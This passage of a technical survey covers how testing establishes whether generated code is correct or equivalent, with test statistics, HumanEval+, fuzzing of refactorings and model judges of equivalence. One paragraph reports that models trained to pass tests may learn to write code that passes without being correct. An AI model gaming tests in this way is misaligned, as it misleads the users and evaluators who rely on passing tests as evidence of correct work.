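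Many of the agents' programs had the same fault. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The 21 programs that failed on any input form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different agent systems. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

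### What random tests support

Suppose a program errs on a share e of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws k of those inputs at random. The program passes each test with probability 1 − e. Since the draws are independent, we can multiply:

$$\Pr[\text{passes all } k \text{ tests}] = (1-e)^k$$

Amrollahi and colleagues calculate this for a program that fails on one input in 10,000. It passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the tester wrongly accepts it about nine times out of ten.

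The formula also explains how faulty programs got through the acceptance tests in 1986. One student typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests. A program with that error rate has a 77% chance of passing 200 tests. Even the worst of the 27 versions, which failed on almost 1% of inputs, had about a 14% chance.

We can also use the formula in the other direction. If a program has passed k tests without a failure, we can rule out any error rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline rate satisfies

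$$(1-e)^k = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\,\ln(1-e) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, which gives e ≈ 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5%, and after a million it is three in a million. All 27 versions from 1986 had error rates below 1.5%.

The bound never reaches zero, so it can't establish equivalence. A program with an error rate above 3/k would pass all k tests less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't make a program that has passed 95% likely to have a lower error rate. That likelihood also depends on how many of the programs were bad to begin with.

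### The assumptions behind the formula

The tester has to draw the test inputs independently of one another, from the inputs the program will receive in use. With binary search, someone who picked array lengths at random from all 32-bit lengths would soon have reached a length at which the old code could fail, while someone who picked from the arrays people actually searched at the time would almost never have done so. The program's error rate differs between these two sets of inputs, and testing estimates the rate only for the set the test inputs came from. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs from a profile that engineers at Boeing considered realistic, and estimated that a million such inputs, each an unusual radar event, corresponded to about 20 years of operation.

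In most test suites for generated code, people choose the cases, often because they expect mistakes there, rather than sampling them at random. Such a suite can be much better at catching familiar mistakes than the same number of random tests, but the rule of three doesn't apply to it.

The formula also assumes that nobody chose the code to fit the tests. A program that stores the answer to every test and returns nonsense for any other input will pass, even though its error rate is close to 100%. Programmers often correct a program after each failure and run the same tests again. A clean final run is then weaker evidence than a clean run on fresh inputs. The same is true when a person or a model optimises code against a fixed set of tests. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that models trained to pass tests may learn to write code that passes them without being correct.

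### Very low failure rates

For most software, an error rate below three in a million would be excellent, but aircraft controls need a far lower one. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight may be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

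These times are so long because the system handles many inputs per second in use, and a test takes about as long as real operation. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only about 16 months. Few systems that control aircraft or reactors can be tested so much faster than they operate.

Butler and Finelli showed why it is dangerous to estimate the reliability of an N-version system by measuring a moderate failure rate for each version and multiplying the rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two particular versions fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But suppose a shared mistake makes them fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and greatly overestimate the system's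 reliability. To show that joint failures are rare enough, they would need about as much testing as it takes to show that a single program is that reliable, which is the testing N-version programming seemed to avoid.

### How far a pass can be trusted

Someone who grades generated code usually has many candidate programs and wants to know how many of those that passed are really equivalent to the reference. This depends on the candidates as well as on the tests. Let p be the share of candidates that are equivalent, and let f be the probability that a non-equivalent candidate passes. If equivalent code always passes, a share p of all candidates passes correctly and a share (1 − p)f passes wrongly. So among the passes, the share that is equivalent is

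$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If 700 of 1,000 candidates are equivalent and the tests let through 20% of the rest, all 700 pass along with 60 others, so 92% of the 760 passing candidates are equivalent. If only 200 are equivalent, they pass along with 160 others, and the share falls to 56% of 360. A candidate that passes the same tests is therefore much less likely to be equivalent on a hard problem, where most candidates are wrong, than on an easy one.

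The pass rate alone doesn't reveal which situation we are in. The first and last rows of this table have the same pass rate:

| Equivalent candidates (p) | Non-equivalent candidates that pass (f) | Pass rate | Equivalent among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 76% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| 20% | 70% | 76% | 26% |

Adding tests reduces f, but often more slowly than one would expect, because the first few tests remove the programs that fail often and leave those that fail rarely. Suppose that 80% of non-equivalent programs fail on half of all inputs, and the rest fail on one input in 10,000. After ten random tests, f is about 20%. After 1,000 tests it is still about 18%, because nearly all the programs with the rare error still pass.

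The formula also assumes no false fails. If the tests reject some equivalent programs, the formula overestimates the share of passing programs that are equivalent.

### Estimating error without an oracle

To measure f directly, we need to know which programs are wrong, but we often have no reference program or sufficiently precise specification to check them against. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to have a model write several programs for the same task and compare them with each other. The paper defines the model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input.

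The error is at least half the incoherence. If a task has one right output for each input and two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that the first is wrong and that the second is wrong. Both come from the same model, so these two probabilities are equal:

$$\text{incoherence} \;\le\; \text{error} + \text{error}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{error} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{incoherence}$$

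If a model's programs disagree 10% of the time, they are wrong at least 5% of the time. This holds for any model and any way of choosing the test inputs, but both rates apply only to those inputs.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. For each task they sampled ten programs and generated 1,000 inputs by randomly changing the benchmark's own test inputs. The programs disagreed with each other on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the researchers observed errors, and on 69% of such tasks in MBPP. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed no disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them using the reference solutions, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.92.

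Disagreement is a good way to compare models, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they are wrong. On MBPP, the average error was 30% and the average incoherence was 12%, which implies only that the error was at least 6%. On the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%. On HumanEval, the average error was 5% on such tasks and 11% over all tasks. Sampling more programs finds more of the tasks with errors, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

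Valentin and colleagues emphasise that the method never raises a false alarm, which is true only if each task has exactly one right output for every input they try. Two correct programs can disagree if the task allows several answers, or if the random changes produce an input that the task doesn't permit.

### Shared mistakes

Comparing programs can't reveal a mistake that all of them make in the same way. If every program a model writes for some task skips negative odd numbers, the programs always agree, so the incoherence is zero however high the error is.

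Programs from the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, then examined the programs that passed three basic tests but failed others. On average, 66% of the pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. The programs share these failures even if part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others.

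Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting improved reliability. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, and voting among programs from different models gave 44%. Comparing programs from different models should therefore reveal more mistakes than comparing several from one model, though still far fewer than if the programs failed independently.

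In an extreme case from the 1986 data, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from California, also failed on all 323. Comparing the two versions' outputs could have revealed version 8's failures only where the two gave different wrong results.

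## Short programming problems: HumanEval and its enlarged test suites

Comparing a model's programs with a correct reference program can reveal a mistake they all share, which comparing them only with each other can't. HumanEval has a reference program for each of its 164 problems. Chen and colleagues reported a score of 28.8% for Codex in 2021. GPT-4 reached 88.4% in 2023, and the best models now score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. In a 2026 software guide, VIPS considers even HumanEval+, an enlarged version, saturated for frontier coding agents, though still useful for research on small models.

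Most HumanEval problems have few tests. Of the 164 problems, 160 have 7.3 tests on average and at most 26. The other four compare the program with the reference on about a hundred random inputs.

### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues presented EvalPlus, a tool that enlarges an existing test suite, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). It generates new inputs and runs the reference program on them to get the expected outputs, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand.

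ChatGPT generates the first inputs. Each prompt contains the reference program, some of the existing test inputs and a request for difficult new ones. Three prompts give about 30 inputs per problem, which serve as seeds. A model is useful because some functions accept only inputs of a special form, such as palindromes, which random generation would rarely produce.

Asking a model for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by changing the seeds mechanically. It picks an input at random and alters it according to its type. It raises or lowers a whole number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts out part of a string. The altered input keeps its type, so the program can usually run on it. Each permitted result joins the pool and may be altered again. This continues until there are 1,000 new inputs or an hour has passed.

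Some altered inputs break the rules of the task, so Liu and colleagues wrote contracts for 83 of the problems. Contracts are checks such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that fails them. It then runs the generated program and the reference on the remaining inputs and compares the outputs. The resulting test suite, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

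EvalPlus can also reduce the suite to save time. It builds a smaller suite by repeatedly adding the most useful remaining test, and stops when the smaller suite runs the same branches of the reference program, exposes the same mutants and rejects the same wrong programs from other models as the full suite. This takes about 16 tests per problem. GPT-4 scores 78.0% on the smaller suite and 76.2% on the full one.

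The three criteria for choosing tests are not equally useful. GPT-4's score falls from 88.4% to 86.0% with tests chosen only to run every branch, to 82.9% with tests chosen only to expose mutants, and to 78.7% with tests chosen because they reject other models' wrong programs. GPT-4's mistakes evidently overlap a good deal with those of other models, as expected from the experiments on shared failures.

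### A false pass

Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a solution that works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    elements = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    elements.sort()
    return list(set(elements))
```

The last line turns the sorted list into a set and back, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. HumanEval's tests include the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for which the program correctly returns [2, 3]. For [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] it correctly returns [2, 3, 4]. HumanEval+ adds a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The right answer is [1, 6, 8], but the program returns [8, 1, 6].

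The standard version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots, and normally puts a small whole number in the slot given by its remainder on division by 8. So numbers from 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1. In both of the original tests above, all the common elements are below 8.

### Scores and rankings

With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 percentage points, from 88.4% to 76.2%. The number of problems it solved fell from 145 to 125, so about one in seven of its programs that HumanEval had accepted was wrong. The reductions of "up-to 19.3-28.9%" in Liu and colleagues' abstract are relative falls for the worst-affected models.

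Allowing more attempts per problem can make the drop in score from the added tests larger or smaller, depending on the model. The score of StableLM, a weak model, fell from 2.7% to 2.6% with one attempt and from 15.8% to 11.9% with a hundred, because more attempts gave it more chances to pass the original tests with a wrong program. ChatGPT's score fell from 69.4% to 62.5% with one attempt but only from 94.0% to 91.1% with a hundred. A strong model usually has a correct program among its hundred attempts, so false passes affect its score less.

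Liu and colleagues also found that weak tests can put models in the wrong order. Their main example is that two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+. This is true when each model writes one program by always choosing the most probable next token. When the models sample at random, the order is the same on both suites:

| Model | Most probable program: HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Random samples: HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
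|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |

WizardCoder leads ChatGPT on HumanEval+ by only two problems out of 164, and with random sampling it trails by eight points. For these three models, the sampling method affected the ranking more than the added tests did.

### Mistakes in the reference programs

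EvalPlus depends on correct reference programs, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the new versions with the old. They found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten is supposed to check whether a date is valid. To catch impossible days in the 30-day months, it rejects a date whenever this condition is true:

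```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, in any month. The program therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake. If EvalPlus had used the old reference program, any added test with a valid date on the 31st would have failed every correct solution.

### Searching with both programs in view

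EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference program but not the program under test. Allamanis and Yin's ProbeGen gives a language model both. The model writes code that generates inputs, and ProbeGen runs both programs on them and gives the model the outputs before its next attempt. In the main experiment, ProbeGen tried three different continuations at the first step and fewer later, and called the model at most 21 times for each pair of programs. The tasks came from LBPP, a newer collection of Python problems.

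One LBPP task gives a map with holes and a list of directions, and asks whether a character can walk from the top left to the bottom right. For each direction in turn, the character must take one or more steps. ProbeGen's first two maps revealed no difference between the reference and a generated program. Its next attempt included this map, where 1 is a hole, with the directions right, bottom, bottom, right:

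```
0 0 1
0 1 0
0 0 0
```

The reference returns False because the first move can only go one step right, to a cell with a hole directly below it. The generated program returns True because its loops start at the current cell, which also allows moves of zero steps. The path can then skip the first "right" and go down the left side and along the bottom. ProbeGen's model had generated a different, mistaken explanation of how the programs might differ. This did no harm, because the proof comes from running the programs.

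Reading the code shows the model what a sensible input looks like and where the two programs might disagree. Anyone reading the program from the first section that returns 0 for [1, 1, 1] sees the exception at once, whereas a random generator has to produce that exact list. ProbeGen found the disagreement about the Greek letter sigma on its fourth attempt. Its model had identified from the start that one program lower-cased whole strings and the other lower-cased them piece by piece, and it eventually tried letters for which this difference might matter.

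Allamanis and Yin compared ProbeGen with Hypothesis, a tool that generates random inputs from a function's declared types. Hypothesis had three minutes of processor time per program. ProbeGen disproved equivalence for 46% of the programs for which Hypothesis found no difference from the reference. Hypothesis also reported many differences that ProbeGen didn't, but a large share of these were spurious, because a type such as "list" gives little information about which lists the task permits.

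ProbeGen also finds spurious counterexamples, for instance by passing a negative number of students. It therefore gives a model the task, the input and the two outputs in a second prompt, and has it judge whether the difference is important. Without this filter, ProbeGen would have rejected about 43% of the programs that had passed LBPP's tests, rather than the 24% given in the first section. The two researchers then checked a sample by hand and judged 77.1% of the remaining counterexamples genuine, which gives the corrected figure of 18.7%. They sometimes disagreed, because it is debatable whether certain edge cases, such as the one with the Greek letters, are spurious.

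The search also misses errors. LBPP's ordinary tests rejected some of the programs for which ProbeGen found no counterexample: 12.5% according to the paper's text, or about 15% according to its table. Allamanis and Yin recommend running the ordinary tests first, because they take less computation, and then using ProbeGen on the programs that pass.

### Competition problems

Programming contests need stronger tests than HumanEval, because a solution must also be fast enough on large inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* includes an audit of three benchmarks. For each benchmark, researchers read one passing program for each of 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved. The program was wrong for 30% of the HumanEval problems and 60% of those from APPS, an older collection. For CodeContests, the team's own collection, 62% of the programs that passed the tests gathered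 from the web were wrong.

These rates don't apply to every model. The small model had 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. Most of those programs must have been wrong, which raises the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4 had one attempt at each problem, and HumanEval+ rejected about 14% of its passing programs.

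The AlphaCode team then generated more tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. These steps raised the average from 12 tests per problem to 204 and cut the false-pass rate to 4%. The 4% figure comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Another 42% of the passing programs gave correct answers but were too slow. The contest site Codeforces doesn't show its long test inputs in full, so the team had mostly short ones to alter.

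*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explains why random inputs often fail to expose slow programs. Suppose a task gives a tree and asks for the total length of the paths from all its nodes to the root. A simple program follows each path separately. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program takes on the order of a million steps. It takes about five billion if the tree is a single chain, but a tester who generates only random trees will almost never produce one.

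HARDTESTGEN therefore prompts a model to describe plausible but flawed solutions, work out which inputs would make them fail, and write programs that generate those inputs. It also makes separate inputs for each kind of answer, so that a yes-or-no problem doesn't get almost all "no" cases. The expected outputs come from human solutions that agree with each other on more than 90% of the inputs. To learn which programs were correct, He and colleagues submitted them to the original contest sites. Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were correct was about 11 percentage points higher with the new tests than with earlier ones.

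More random tests are a poor substitute for such targeted ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, ran growing numbers of random tests on wrong human solutions and found that the share they caught levelled off below 100%. They explain this by correlation between tests. If the average correlation is ρ, then n tests are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

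independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, even a million tests are worth no more than ten. The formula is only an approximation. If a generator has any chance of triggering a particular fault, enough independent draws from it will eventually do so. But if the generator never makes a chain, the millionth tree is no more use than the first.

Ma and colleagues also took programs that had passed LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark of contest problems, and submitted them to the practice site LeetCode. LeetCode's private tests rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. The team's method, which uses correct and incorrect human solutions to guide a model, caught 90.6% of known wrong programs, but it caught every known wrong program on only 32.6% of the problems.

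Newer work aims tests at individual programs, much as contestants on Codeforces try to break each other's solutions. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a program, runs small experiments on it and then generates an input to make it fail. Shi and colleagues used the resulting tests to extend CodeContests+, a 2025 successor to CodeContests in which models generate and validate the tests. They compared the result with earlier suites, including TACO, whose inputs come directly from a model. The last two columns are for 1,000 problems with one right output per input, and leave out forbidden inputs:

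| Test suite | Inputs that the task permits | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 76.3% | 99.0% |
| HARDTESTGEN | 97.3% | 79.3% | 98.3% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 83.7% | 96.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| With CodeHacker's tests | 100% | 96.3% | 95.9% |

Part of the rise from 85.7% to 96.3% is to be expected, because Shi and colleagues wrote the new tests to break wrong programs in this dataset, then measured how many of the dataset's wrong programs failed. New programs are a fairer check, and the effect on them was smaller, with the scores of five model configurations falling by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

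### How much stronger suites solve

Stronger test suites have removed many false passes, and anyone who uses HumanEval's original tests today is accepting errors that are easy to catch. The stronger suites have been less useful for ranking models. Gemini-3.0-Flash led GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points before Shi and colleagues applied their tests and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards. They conclude that GPT-5-Mini is "actually more robust", but these differences are too small to show that either model is better. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed about five points ahead of both.

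More fundamentally, most of these studies call a program correct if a contest site accepted it, but those sites also use a finite set of tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 human-written programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted. Five coding agents each wrote up to 50 tests per problem, having seen only the problem and one correct solution. Together, their tests showed that 906 of the accepted programs (4.4%) were wrong. This is a minimum for the programs examined. It is not an estimate for the whole site, because the sample contained only the first 200 accepted programs for each problem.

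Such errors can make a better test look worse. *CodeContests-O* (2026) describes a system that revises its tests when they reject a program labelled correct. Xie and colleagues point out that if the label is wrong, the system will change a test that was right. Some of the programs labelled correct that CodeHacker's tests rejected may also be wrong, as Shi and colleagues believe, but we can't tell how many from the acceptance rate alone.

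The audit also shows that counterexamples need careful checking. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 further programs that had failed only on inputs the problem forbids. Without this check, more than half of the reported errors would have been unfounded. They took the expected output from eight accepted solutions, which could also be wrong. For 125 programs that one agent's tests had flagged, a vote among 80 accepted solutions supported the flagged program's output, so the team stopped counting it as an error. Almost all of these cases came from one problem. People later reviewed a sample of 203 of the final findings and overturned none.

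Models have become much better at writing such tests. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 36.5% at exposing faulty programs and only 20.9% when the fault was slowness. All the models tested were well behind human experts. A year later, Xie and colleagues' agents wrote tests that caught 91.9% to 93.2% of programs that AtCoder had rejected for reasons other than slowness, while AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6%. The two kinds of suite missed different programs. AtCoder's tests caught 1,136 that the tests from OpenAI's Codex agent missed, so running both is better than replacing one with the other.

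All these detection rates are shares of the errors already found. Xie and colleagues also tried 41 Codeforces problems from 2026, for which no official tests were available. Of the 596 programs that had passed the sample tests, 63 were exposed as wrong by at least one of the six test suites in the comparison. An agent's tests caught 95.2% of these 63, compared with 80.9% for the method behind CodeContests+. The other 533 may include wrong programs that all six suites missed.

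## Refactored code: test suites compared with fuzzing and with a model's judgement

Refactoring means rewriting a program to make it simpler, faster or easier to maintain without changing what it does. A contest program has to meet the task description, but a refactored program only has to be equivalent to the original, including its mistakes. HumanEval's old date checker rejected 31 December 1999, so a refactored version should reject it too. Accepting the date would be a repair, which may be welcome, but whoever asked for the refactoring needs to know that the behaviour has changed, because other code may depend on the old behaviour.

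The original program also serves as the oracle, so the tester needs no stored answers but must still decide which inputs are allowed and what counts as behaviour. For instance, running time can't count if the change is meant to make the program faster.

Even tools that refactor by fixed rules make mistakes. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, examined 226 faulty refactorings by three popular Java development environments. One comes from IntelliJ IDEA's "Extract Method" command, which moves a piece of code into a new method and puts a call in its place:

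```java
// before
if (c) System.out.println(x[0]); else System.out.println("ok");
// after: the statement above has moved into g
g(c, x[0]);
```

If `x` is an empty array and `c` is false, the original prints "ok". The new version crashes, because Java evaluates `x[0]` before it calls `g`. A test suite catches this only if one of its tests combines an empty array with a false condition.

### Differential fuzzing

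Differential testing compares two programs by running them on the same inputs. In differential fuzzing, a fuzzer generates those inputs in bulk. The tester first describes the permitted inputs, for example "a list of whole numbers and a position in it". The fuzzer produces strings of bytes, and a short adapter turns each string into arguments that fit the description. Both programs then run on these arguments, and any input that makes their outputs differ is a distinguishing input. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It builds new inputs from those that reached new code, which helps it satisfy conditions that random inputs rarely meet.

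Suppose someone asks a model to simplify this function, which removes repeated items from a list:

```python
def unique(xs):
    result = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Someone refactoring this function might be tempted to replace the whole body with `return list(set(xs))`. Both versions return [1, 2, 3] on [1, 2, 2, 3], and the replacement would pass a suite in which every list contained small numbers in ascending order. A fuzzer would soon try a list like [3, 1], which the original returns unchanged but the replacement returns as [1, 3].

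Another candidate, `return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, keeps the order and is equivalent for lists of numbers or strings. But it raises an error on a list of lists, because Python can't use a list as a dictionary key. The fuzzer can report this difference only if the tester's description of the permitted inputs includes lists of lists.

### Fuzzing refactorings by six models

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used differential fuzzing to test code refactored by six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o). The models refactored reference programs from HumanEval and from samples of MBPP and APPS. The researchers used one prompt to request a faster program and another to request a more concise one. Both prompts included an instruction to return the original unchanged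 if the model couldn't improve it safely. The models produced 4,368 refactorings.

Atheris then generated 2,000 inputs for each function from HumanEval or MBPP, and 1,000 for each of the longer programs from APPS. The descriptions of permitted inputs came from the pair's earlier work, *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025), in which GPT-4 inferred them and people checked them. A refactoring counted as non-equivalent if its output differed from the original's on even one input.

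Dristi and Dwyer removed refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, which left 3,538. Of these, 933 (26%) were non-equivalent. The share ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to 35.1% for Codestral. It was about 26% both when the prompt asked for a more concise program and when it asked for one restructured for speed.

They then checked which of the 933 passed the benchmarks' own tests, and 202 did. The last column of this table isn't in the paper, but follows from its counts:

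| Dataset | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed the suite | Share of passes that were non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) | 9.6% |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (22%) | 7.2% |

The suites missed about 22% of the non-equivalent refactorings. Someone whose refactoring has just passed its tests wants a different figure, which is the chance that it is non-equivalent anyway. Fuzzing found no difference for 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 refactorings. If all of these also passed their suites, 2,605 + 202 = 2,807 passed in total, and the share of non-equivalent ones was

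$$\frac{202}{2807} \approx 7.2\%$$

Dristi and Dwyer don't report how many of the 2,605 passed. If some failed, the 202 are a larger share of those that passed. There may also be more than 202 non-equivalent passes, because others could differ from the original on inputs that the fuzzer never tried. So at least 7% of the passing refactorings were non-equivalent, provided that the 202 differences were genuine.

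APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its suites missed just as large a share. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. Another possible reason is that APPS programs are longer, which leaves more room for unusual mistakes. The data can't separate the two explanations, but either way, the number of tests doesn't reliably predict how much a suite will catch.

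### How far to trust the fuzzer

Fuzzing is a finite test, so the 2,605 refactorings that passed it may include non-equivalent ones. If the 2,000 inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would put the error rate on such inputs below about 0.15%. That bound is useful, but a program can meet it and still contain a fault like the one in binary search, which appears only on enormous arrays.

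A mistake in the description of permitted inputs, by contrast, creates spurious differences. Allamanis and Yin used a second prompt to filter these out. Dristi and Dwyer relied on descriptions that people had checked, but they do not report checking the individual counterexamples. Their rule also counts a change in the order of results as a difference, even where the original task allowed any order. That is reasonable for a refactoring, because callers may rely on the old order, but it would be too strict for grading solutions to the task.

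The 830 refactorings that timed out or didn't compile make up 19% of the total. A program that doesn't compile isn't equivalent to one that does, though its user will notice at once. Counting all 830 as non-equivalent would raise the overall rate from 26% to 40%. That is probably too harsh, because some of the timeouts may have come from slow originals. (The published sample sizes also contain an error somewhere. A hundred APPS problems, six models and two prompts give 1,200 refactorings, but the analysis includes 1,265.)

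The age of the models is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far better at programming, so 26% is not an estimate for them. It is harder to guess how the 22% would change. Better models make fewer of the crude mistakes that tests catch most easily, so the suites could miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

### Pairs with known answers

A model can also read two programs and judge whether they are equivalent. This needs no test inputs, and it works even on code that nobody can run, such as an old system whose hardware is gone. To measure how accurate these judgements are, researchers need pairs for which they already know the answer, and tests can't prove that a pair is equivalent.

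EquiBench avoids this problem in most of its categories by using transformations that preserve behaviour by design. Its 2,400 program pairs are split into six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs.

The C category starts from randomly generated programs. A tool based on compiler analysis finds "dead" code, which has no effect on the program's state. Deleting dead code gives an equivalent program, and deleting live code gives a non-equivalent one. For graphics processors, a compiler produces several versions of one calculation with different loop arrangements, and the non-equivalent pairs match versions of different calculations. For machine code, a tool called Stoke searches for a faster version of a short program and then proves that the two are equivalent. In one such pair, the first program counts the 1s in a number's binary form with a loop, and the second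 uses a single processor instruction.

The other three categories consist of Python programs from contest sites. One renames variables, which can't change what a program does. The other two pair different submissions to the same problem, and their labels do depend on tests, because EquiBench treated two submissions as equivalent if the site had accepted both.

They asked 17 models for a yes-or-no answer on every pair. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall:

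| Category | Basis for the label "equivalent" | o3-mini | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, dead code removed | Compiler analysis | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Graphics-processor programs | Compiler transformation | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Machine code | Formal proof | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Python, variables renamed | Renaming | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| Python, different submissions | Contest tests | 84.2% | 67.3% |
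| Python, different submissions, variables renamed | Contest tests | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| All | | 78.0% | 62.8% |

The models often mistook a large change in form for a change in behaviour. On the graphics-processor programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The 90.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the two programs in each non-equivalent pair perform different calculations. To test a subtler difference, the EquiBench team took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so that one thread could read data before another had finished writing it. They made a second faulty version by deleting a different waiting instruction. The model judged both faulty versions equivalent to the original, and corrected itself only after a hint about the missing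 instructions.

### Human-written programs in different languages

Programs that solve the same problem in different languages may share almost no text. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) took human-written C++, Java and Python programs from CodeContests. For each problem and language, they picked two programs that had passed all the tests and one that had failed, then paired them within and across languages.

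The best of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, did about as well across languages as within the same language. It recognised 80–84% of equivalent pairs in the same language and 81–85% across languages. For non-equivalent pairs, the figures were 83–93% and 87–93%. Some smaller models gave the same answer for nearly every pair. Mistral-7B called almost every pair equivalent, so it was right on all the equivalent pairs but on at most 3% of the others.

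Problem difficulty mattered much more. On the easiest problems, o4-mini judged 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent. On the hardest, the figures were 54.2% and 33.3%. If half the pairs are equivalent, its "equivalent" verdicts are right about 94% of the time on the easiest problems and 62% of the time on the hardest.

The verdicts also varied between runs. Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini 900 pairs three times each, and its answer changed for 18% of them. They then examined 81 pairs on which it had disagreed with the label at least twice. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, also disagreed with the label on 24 of these. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected nine of the 81, and the researchers read through the other 72. The most common failure, with 21 cases, was to understand a program's general approach but overlook a detail of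 how it runs. For example, two programs collected prime factors, but only one divided out each factor after finding it.

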